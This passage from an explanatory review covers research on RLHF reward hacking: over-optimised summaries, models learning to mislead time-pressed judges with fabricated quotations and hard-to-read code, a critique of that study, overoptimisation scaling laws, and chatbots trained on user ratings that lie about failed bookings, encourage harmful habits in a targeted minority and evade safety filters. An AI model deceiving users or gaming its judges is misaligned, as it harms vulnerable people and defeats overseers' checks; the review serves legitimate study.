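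In an earlier project that used a similar method, paid labellers rated the models' summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often the labellers agreed with the researchers. They agreed on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

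With judges like these, training on approval improved the summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explains some of the improvement, because the models learned to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. They also gave its summaries higher marks for accuracy and coverage of the post.

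The researchers then tested the effect of optimising more heavily against a reward model. Using an earlier version of theirs, they trained a series of models with different distance penalties, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

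One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. An over-optimised model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Other summaries from the same model share its odd vocabulary, including the misspelling, and many end with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

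This is obviously bad writing, so the labellers' comparisons exposed the problem. The reward model failed on text unlike anything people had rated, but it was reasonably accurate on ordinary summaries. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, for instance, the larger version scored the correct original higher 97% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that a bad summary is a fairly harmless mistake, because anyone can find it by reading the original. They expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot.

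### Correctness, approval and the training score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose tasks that people find hard to check in the time they have. Their analysis uses three rewards:

- **The oracle reward**, $R^*$, is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not.
- **The human reward**, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of one person with limited time.
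- **The training reward**, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic stand-in for that person, because asking people about every output during training would cost too much.

The garbled Reddit summaries scored well only on the training reward, which stands in for human judgement. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model could also learn to get higher ratings from human judges without becoming more correct. If the training reward favours the same misleading arguments that people do, a model that learns to exploit it will fool people as well.

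Wen and colleagues tested this on two data sets with known correct answers. QuALITY contains questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, and groups of three to five people without time limits had settled which answers were right. The researchers kept the correct answer to each question and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. APPS contains programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

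Training on the reading questions used two different reward models. The task-specific one was trained to predict people's verdicts on answers and arguments, using data from an earlier study that set its judges no time limit. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model for APPS, so they ran a pilot study and found that people mostly checked a program by writing simple tests, 2.4 on average. They therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This rule agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as two people agreed with each other (0.63).

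The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the reading questions and kept 35, dropping people whose accuracy in practice rounds was very low, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students, all with experience in Python. Judges had 3 minutes for a reading question, with the passage on the screen, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on tests of their own. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an output. Nobody saw the same question twice. Judges rated their confidence that the output was correct from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, and the researchers counted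 anything above 50% as approval.

Training left correctness almost unchanged in all three settings, but it changed the verdicts:

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | False-positive rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
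| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

The last column shows that the share of wrong verdicts rose after training, which rules out another innocent explanation, that training simply made every argument more appealing, whether the answer was right or wrong. About half the reading answers were correct, so the extra approvals of right and wrong answers would then have cancelled out, leaving the share of wrong verdicts unchanged. Under the task-specific reward model it reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

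These judges were already struggling before the model was trained. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but they had only three minutes and typically used all of them. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

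Error rates rose for most judges, not just a few gullible ones, with increases for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming. The increase was clearly significant for reading ($p = 0.003$ in both settings) but only just passed the usual threshold for programming ($p = 0.049$), which had 10 judges.

### How wrong answers got through

The judges also wrote down their reasons, which Wen and colleagues compared with the outputs. Both the starting model and the trained one made up evidence on the reading questions, but the trained model's was more convincing. One question was what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The starting model defended the wrong answer with generalities, while the trained model defended it with what looked like quotations from the passage, including a claimed gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy.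 The judge accepted the trained model's answer, citing the statistics.

In other cases the trained model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a judge who looked them up would find them. It also defended the same answer throughout, while the starting model sometimes gave itself away by switching from one answer to the other. When the trained model reasoned badly, its fallacies tended to be subtler than the starting model's.

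People reasonably want an argument to be consistent and to include relevant quotations. The starting model's wrong answers lacked these qualities, so judges could treat a muddled argument as a sign of a wrong answer. Training removed that sign without making the answers more accurate.

For programming, the reward is more directly connected to the result, because judges relied on simple tests and training rewarded programs for passing simple tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five, although the model had never been given those particular tests.

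The trained model's programs were also harder to read. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions and more complex branching. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the judge quickly found the mistake because the code was clearly laid out. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but the judge couldn't follow its nested loops. It passed every additional test the judge wrote, and the judge accepted it. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

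As a control, the researchers trained the same models on the oracle reward. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the model trained this way learned to choose better answers but not to explain them well, and many judges marked themselves unsure. This suggests that the damage came from the imperfect training rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

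Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such a probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. On Wen and colleagues' own models, it did little better than guessing. This may be because a sleeper agent has two modes that a probe can learn to tell apart, whereas a model that has only learned to write plausible programs may contain no sign that a particular program is wrong.

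Wen and colleagues called the misleading behaviour they found "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended". Their main claim to novelty was that it appeared under a standard RLHF procedure, without their asking for it. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, for example, the deceptive paragraphs came from a model instructed to deceive.

### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this result but ended up disputing it. (Carroll had also led the work on changing preferences.) They posted their analysis on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and a version appeared in 2026 in the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people,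 but they dispute the experimental evidence.

They first ran the original code for the reading questions with the general reward model and reproduced the published pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the code already answered B in 88.5% of cases. If the correct answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, whatever the questions.

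A possible explanation is in the code, which shortened each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens before the model saw it. Llama 2 could take at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not this much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86 to 88% of cases. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

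The reward models had even less information, because they never saw the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one.

Because of these two gaps, the model usually can't work out the right answer, and it would gain little if it could, since the reward model can't recognise it either. But the model can still raise its score by arguing more convincingly. In the bridge example, this would be like neither the planner nor the reviewer having the soil survey, while the developers kept rewarding whichever report sounded best informed.

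Stiennon and colleagues had avoided this problem because their reward model read the post along with the summary. The human judges in Wen and colleagues' study also had the passage, though little time to use it, so they were considerably better informed than the reward model that stood in for them.

This explanation can hold even though accuracy rose in the control with the oracle reward. A reward based on the right answers can teach a model to use clues in the wording of the options, or to find the answer in the minority of shortened stories that contain it. A reward model that scores arguments without ever having seen the story gives much weaker guidance of that kind.

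The programming experiment also had a milder truncation problem. The code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The tight limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be one reason judges found them hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of its effect.

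### The corrected run and the ablation

They reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the model in training and the reward model. This required longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts. The model had to reason before answering, and the reward model's instructions identified which quotations really occurred in the story.

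In this run, accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after it, and the reward model's scores rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This run changed several things at once. To separate their effects, Chandna and colleagues did an ablation, a rerun with one change reversed. They kept the new model and prompts but again gave the model only a short piece of the story and the reward model none of it.

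| Run | Did the models get the full story? | Model and prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, repeated | No | Original | Fell slightly |
| Corrected set-up | Yes | New | Rose to 72% |
| Ablation | No | New | Stayed close to chance |

The difference between the corrected run and the ablation shows that most of the gain in accuracy came from having the story. But reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues defined as a rising training reward together with falling accuracy, disappeared in the ablation even though the story was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must have helped remove it, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately, so we can't tell which one did.

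In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing information, but their own ablation withheld the same information and the hacking did not return. A safer reading is that the original decline in accuracy depended on a combination of conditions and disappeared when some of them changed. They suggest something similar when they call the original result fragile.

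Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than what Wen and colleagues measured. It would exclude a model whose accuracy stayed near 50% while its arguments became more persuasive, because accuracy hadn't fallen, but people might still accept more of that model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study in any of their runs, so it is unknown whether people would have accepted more wrong answers from the model in the ablation.

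They reran only one of the three settings. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though it also had no access to the story and they saw no reason why it would not have the same problem. They explain that each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days and that they could do only one run at a time.

### The original authors' reply

Before publishing, Chandna and colleagues discussed their findings with authors from the original study, but they did not reach agreement. The original study's first author explained that the reward model was not given the story because the human judges in an earlier study of AI debate had also judged without the full text. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a debate between two sides or a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine.

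In a written reply that accompanied the forum version, Wen and colleagues defend the realism of the experiment and the word "unintended". They say they left the story out on purpose, to simulate people who have too little time to check a long text. They describe truncation as common in popular training software. They argue that the largest laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long documents, but many other companies do not.

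On intent, they reply that they built flaws into the rewards but did not prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or reward it for misleading people. They argue that using a reward the model can exploit does not mean they intended the exploitation, since every reward model fitted to human preferences has flaws. They call the experiment a model organism, meaning a system that researchers give a particular weakness in order to study it. They add that intent is a matter of degree and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as intended.

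The point about intent is fair. Rewarding an uninformed judge's approval is different from telling a model to lie, and the human judges played no part in the reward the model trained on. Wrong answers still became more convincing to these judges, which shows that an exploit learned on a stand-in for human judges can also work on people.

The defence that the setup is realistic is weaker. Time pressure makes a judge worse at checking a quotation, but a person with three minutes can still search the passage for one sentence, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. Although developers do shorten long documents, a developer who wanted correct answers would have reason to worry about a model that is right half the time on questions with two options.

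The original paper also presented its procedure as standard and innocuous, not as a model organism with built-in flaws. Chandna and colleagues complain that it never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs, without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so readers could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

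### The size of the effect

The dispute over bugs in the training code does not change how people judged the outputs. Judges accepted 65 to 70% of the trained models' wrong reading answers, compared with 41 to 47% before training. Because of the bugs, the figures show what can happen when a reward model scores arguments without access to the facts, but they are a poor estimate of what happens when it has that access.

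Even a corrected reward model could teach a system to make its remaining mistakes more convincing, but rough arithmetic suggests that the gain in accuracy would outweigh this. In the original general-reward setting, about 48% of answers were wrong before training and judges accepted 46.7% of those, so accepted wrong answers made up about 22% of the total. After training, they made up about 35%. In the corrected run, only 28% of answers were wrong after training. In the worst case, these would be as persuasive as the wrong answers in the original study, and judges would accept 70.2% of them. Accepted wrong answers would then make up about 20% of the total, down from about 24% before training.

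In that case people would hold fewer false beliefs after training, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch. This is better for someone who asks a single question, but someone who has to find the errors, such as an engineer reviewing a bridge plan, would have fewer to find and more trouble finding them. The assumption about persuasiveness could be too pessimistic or, with a more capable model, too optimistic. To measure persuasiveness instead of assuming it, researchers would have to show people the corrected model's answers and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

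The criticism about missing facts applies less to the programming result. Its reward was openly a simple rule that imitates how people check code, and a pilot study had found that judges rely on simple tests. But most developers who train a model on programming problems with 34 tests would use more than the two easiest. The result is more relevant where no thorough set of tests exists and a reviewer tries a few inputs before approving the code. It is also based on 10 students and is only just statistically significant.

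*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF raised satisfaction while reducing candour. Evaluators gave the top rating of 5 to more than 80% of the trained model's responses, which the paper describes as a 48% increase over the starting model. On the Marketplace benchmark, training increased all four kinds of misleading language the study counted: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). These figures measure ratings and wording, not how often readers ended up believing something false, which the false-positive rate in Wen and colleagues' study was designed to estimate.

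## Experiments with simulated judges, users and audiences

Wen and colleagues used 45 paid judges to measure false-positive rates, and those judges saw outputs only from before and after training. Following a system through every stage of training, or comparing dozens of training runs, would take far more people, so researchers often use a second model as the judge. Its verdicts cost very little, and it allows experiments that would be unethical to run on people, such as training a chatbot on gamblers' approval to see whether it encourages them to gamble. Because the researchers choose the judge, they can also define the true score themselves and measure exactly how far a proxy departs from it. But the results apply to people only if people would have reacted as the simulation did.

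### The over-optimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues had found that heavy optimisation eventually made summaries less popular with labellers, but each point on their curve needed a new batch of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted such curves in much more detail by replacing the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true measure of an answer's quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of these proxies and recorded how the proxy and gold scores changed.

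They compared best-of-$n$ selection, with the proxy picking the answer, and reinforcement learning. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimisation by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the optimised one and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same distance that RLHF usually penalises. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

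$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model scores 0. The number $\alpha$ determines how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data, and their values depend on the proxy's size and how many comparisons it was trained on.

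For best-of-$n$ selection, $d^2$ equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the formula can be used to calculate the gold score for a given number of answers, $n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen here only for illustration, the gold score is 0.83 when the proxy is used to choose from 10 answers, and it peaks at 1 with about 150. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000 answers and returns to 0 with about 24 million, which is no better than taking the first answer the model writes. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising, eventually almost in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

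The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly than the best-of-$n$ curve. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-$n$ curve returns to 0 at twice the distance of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues do not expect its formula to hold close to the starting model. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

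If the proxy's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, they would only slow the gold score's rise, as in the bridge arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the score's fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies made the fall gentler. Training on more comparisons also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

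A distance penalty did not raise the best gold score a model could reach at a given distance. It only made training stop sooner, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Optimising a larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) improved the gold score less, because the larger model started with a higher score, but the score peaked at almost the same distance.

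Training methods that skip the separate reward model follow the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic fit.

More recent work has looked at how much extra data raises the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat answers as having independent true values on a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a developer with $M$ comparisons, who lets the model move by a divergence of at most $K$, can expect a gain over the starting model of no more than

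$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $N$ values drawn from a bell curve lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, letting the model move further cannot raise the limit and may lead to over-optimisation.

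Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could deliver grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The 70-billion-parameter model only supplied the labels, and they selected and reweighted existing answers without training a model on the proxy.

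All these curves describe over-optimisation against a reward model. They can't show what happens when the annotators are wrong, because the experiments treat the gold model as always right. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what their set-up leaves out. In the bridge example, the same set-up would measure how well the reward model predicts the council's vote and ignore the gravel. The researchers also consider their language models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves might not hold for models that can.

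### Recommender systems

To study manipulation, researchers need a simulated person whom the system can influence, and they simulated users of recommender systems before users of chatbots. A recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning what its users like or by changing the users through its recommendations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a change in the learning algorithm or training procedure can unintentionally start to reward the second route. Their remedy worked in simple tests but not well in a simulated recommender system. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied "user tampering" by recommender systems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites that study as part of the empirical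 evidence that systems trained on user feedback have an incentive to influence people in problematic ways.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups

Williams and colleagues tested whether the same incentive would affect a chatbot trained on its users' ratings. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to a batch of simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The rest went unused, much as most real conversations get no rating.

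A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to write ones like those with a thumbs-down. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot talked to new users in the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

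| Setting | The user's situation | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or do something else harmful | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
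| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it, because the simulated user then enjoys it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their ideology | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, though it gave some bad advice on actions and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. For example, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it, as long as she replaced it after a win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

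Williams and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and found similar increases in harmful behaviour. An earlier version of their experiment used a different training method and produced similar results more slowly. They therefore attribute the harmful behaviour more to the feedback than to the training method.

### The failed booking

The booking setting is closest to the problem of a judge who sees only part of what happened. A user asks for a flight, the chatbot calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated user rated honest replies poorly because it disliked errors. After training, the chatbot often told the user that the booking had succeeded. At other times it ignored the failed attempt and asked for more details, or raised doubts about the trip, such as bad weather at the destination.

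This resembles the CUDA example from Lang and colleagues, in which an agent gained by discarding error messages, but the judge in that example knew that a log with no error messages might hide a failure and allowed for it. The simulated traveller rates only the reply and never finds out that they have no ticket. A real customer would find out at the airport and might return to give a thumbs-down, but the rating that rewarded the lie would already be in the training data.

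The chatbot's standing instructions may have made the lie easier to find. It was told to give users a great experience, and that they would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. It was also told not to provide ticket details unless a tool call had succeeded, but it learned in training to disregard that rule because the simulated users rewarded the result.

### Targeting a small minority

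Few people in therapy want their therapist to approve of everything they do, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users of the therapy setting into "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and others who rewarded advice against it. In the overspending scenario, for example, the gameable user wanted the chatbot to endorse the spending, while the other user wanted it to object. The chatbot also saw notes on each user's character, for instance that a gameable user trusted its advice even when it defied common sense.

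Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. Telling the users apart earned it the highest ratings from both groups, since encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from the other 98%, and giving everyone good advice would have lost the approval of the 2%. An inspector who reads a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find about two harmful ones, and might take them for isolated mistakes.

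The chatbot could also identify gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In further experiments, half the users were gameable. When the only difference in their notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use notes about character. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the users, it could still pick up differences during the conversation, but much less accurately, and it gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

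Paid annotators are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can learn what annotators tend to rate highly, but not which annotator likes to hear that smoking is fine. With users, the notes and stored memories that help a chatbot personalise its advice also help it identify those who reward bad advice.

Williams and colleagues then asked chatbots from the therapy setting to write out their reasoning before replying. One simulated user was a restaurant owner trying to stay off methamphetamine. When his character notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the reasoning was that the drug would help him keep his job. When the notes were different, the reasoning was that he should find other ways to stay alert. The written reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, which the researchers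 call "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They do not treat it as proof of an intention to manipulate, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

### Two safeguards that failed

Developers who train on user ratings would presumably add some protection, so Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. The data came from public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. Even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased.

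Adding safety data to the training improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the latter using questions from Sharma and colleagues. But even without that data, the harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The tests contained nothing resembling a trusting patient with a gambling problem, so they rarely triggered the harmful behaviour the chatbots had learned. With the safety data, some chatbots looked less harmful on the tests than the original model, which could have convinced a developer that the data was working as protection.

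The other safeguard used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, even if the user had rated them highly. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that trained the chatbot to avoid whatever the filter had rejected. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

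In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. It might suggest other dates or destinations without mentioning the error, which reads like ordinary travel advice. Unlike the user, the filter had access to the tool's error message, and its instructions named hiding errors as an example of deception. It still let many of these conversations through, so this subtler manipulation scored higher than the false claims.

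Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and those that remained were borderline at worst. The chatbot still learned to write clearly harmful replies, apparently by extending the tendency in the borderline ones. A filter can therefore classify individual training examples fairly well without preventing the chatbot from learning harmful behaviour from those that remain.

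The learned behaviour also spread to settings outside training. A chatbot trained only to give advice on actions consistently lied about failed bookings. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect conversations from the training data and design tests specifically for this problem.

### Competing for an audience

A business that trains a model on its customers' choices may think of them as data on which messages sell, rather than as ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of training for sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts. They named the result after "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about destructive competition.

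El and Zou gave a model a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and had it write two messages based on it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. The model was trained to write more like the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the comments, which contain more information than the choice alone. El and Zou trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,024 new items per task.

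The simulated audience then chose between messages from the trained and untrained versions, while GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | How often the audience chose the trained model | Harmful content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
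| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

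The audience in the sales task saw the pitches but not the product description, so a false claim could help a pitch and customers could not check it. In the social media task, one post inflated the number of deaths reported in the news article.

The paper's summary makes these results more dramatic by combining figures from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from training on choices alone, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from training with text feedback. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in vote share with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training run. The "sales", "vote share" and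 "engagement" figures are all percentage points above an even split between two messages, so the 6.3% does not mean that a company would sell 6.3% more products.

The percentage increases in deception also start from low rates. In sales, Qwen went from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 13, which could easily be chance. The rise in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to about 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. The other increases are more convincing together than individually, because they consistently point in the same direction. Qwen's sales results also don't fit the idea of a bargain very well, because training hardly made its pitches more popular.

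El and Zou checked one result with people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. On this task at least, what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real ones. They did not measure whether the descriptions led people to believe anything false.

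### From simulated people to real ones

Williams and colleagues wrote their users' weaknesses into the simulation. A model told to reward encouragement of overspending will do so, and it isn't surprising that training on its ratings produces a chatbot that encourages overspending. The results the researchers did not write in are more informative: how quickly a safety-trained model changed, how precisely it learned to single out 2% of users, and how it got past the filter.

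They answer the objection mainly with the 2% experiment, arguing that only a few people need to resemble the gameable users, as long as the chatbot can recognise them. They also say they wanted to show that such behaviour can arise in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. They concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to keep failing, or for a harmful action to reliably lead to better ratings.

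That answer is better evidence that targeting is possible than that it is likely. The simulated minority was small, but its members always wanted encouragement, and their notes often identified them. Real users are less consistent, and someone who likes an encouraging reply tonight may resent it tomorrow. The colour experiment shows that a chatbot can use any clue that happens to correlate with the ratings, which makes this inconsistency less reassuring, but there too the clue was perfectly reliable.

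A trained system may also exploit flaws that only the simulated judge has. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that an attacker can search for gibberish that even leading reward models score above GPT-5's answers. By contrast, the chatbots in the thumbs-up experiment told users what they wanted to hear, which works on humans too, and the lie about the booking depended on information that a real customer would also lack. But a language model also assessed how harmful most of the replies were, and its judgments could be wrong. For instance, when it did not know that a user was gullible, it often failed to count encouragement to overspend as harmful.

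Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite the results from human judges in Wen and colleagues' study, and argue that real users should be easier to game than those judges, since a chatbot knows more about its users. That evidence is now weaker, because Micah Carroll, who co-led the Williams study, later helped to show that missing information had distorted the training in one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments.

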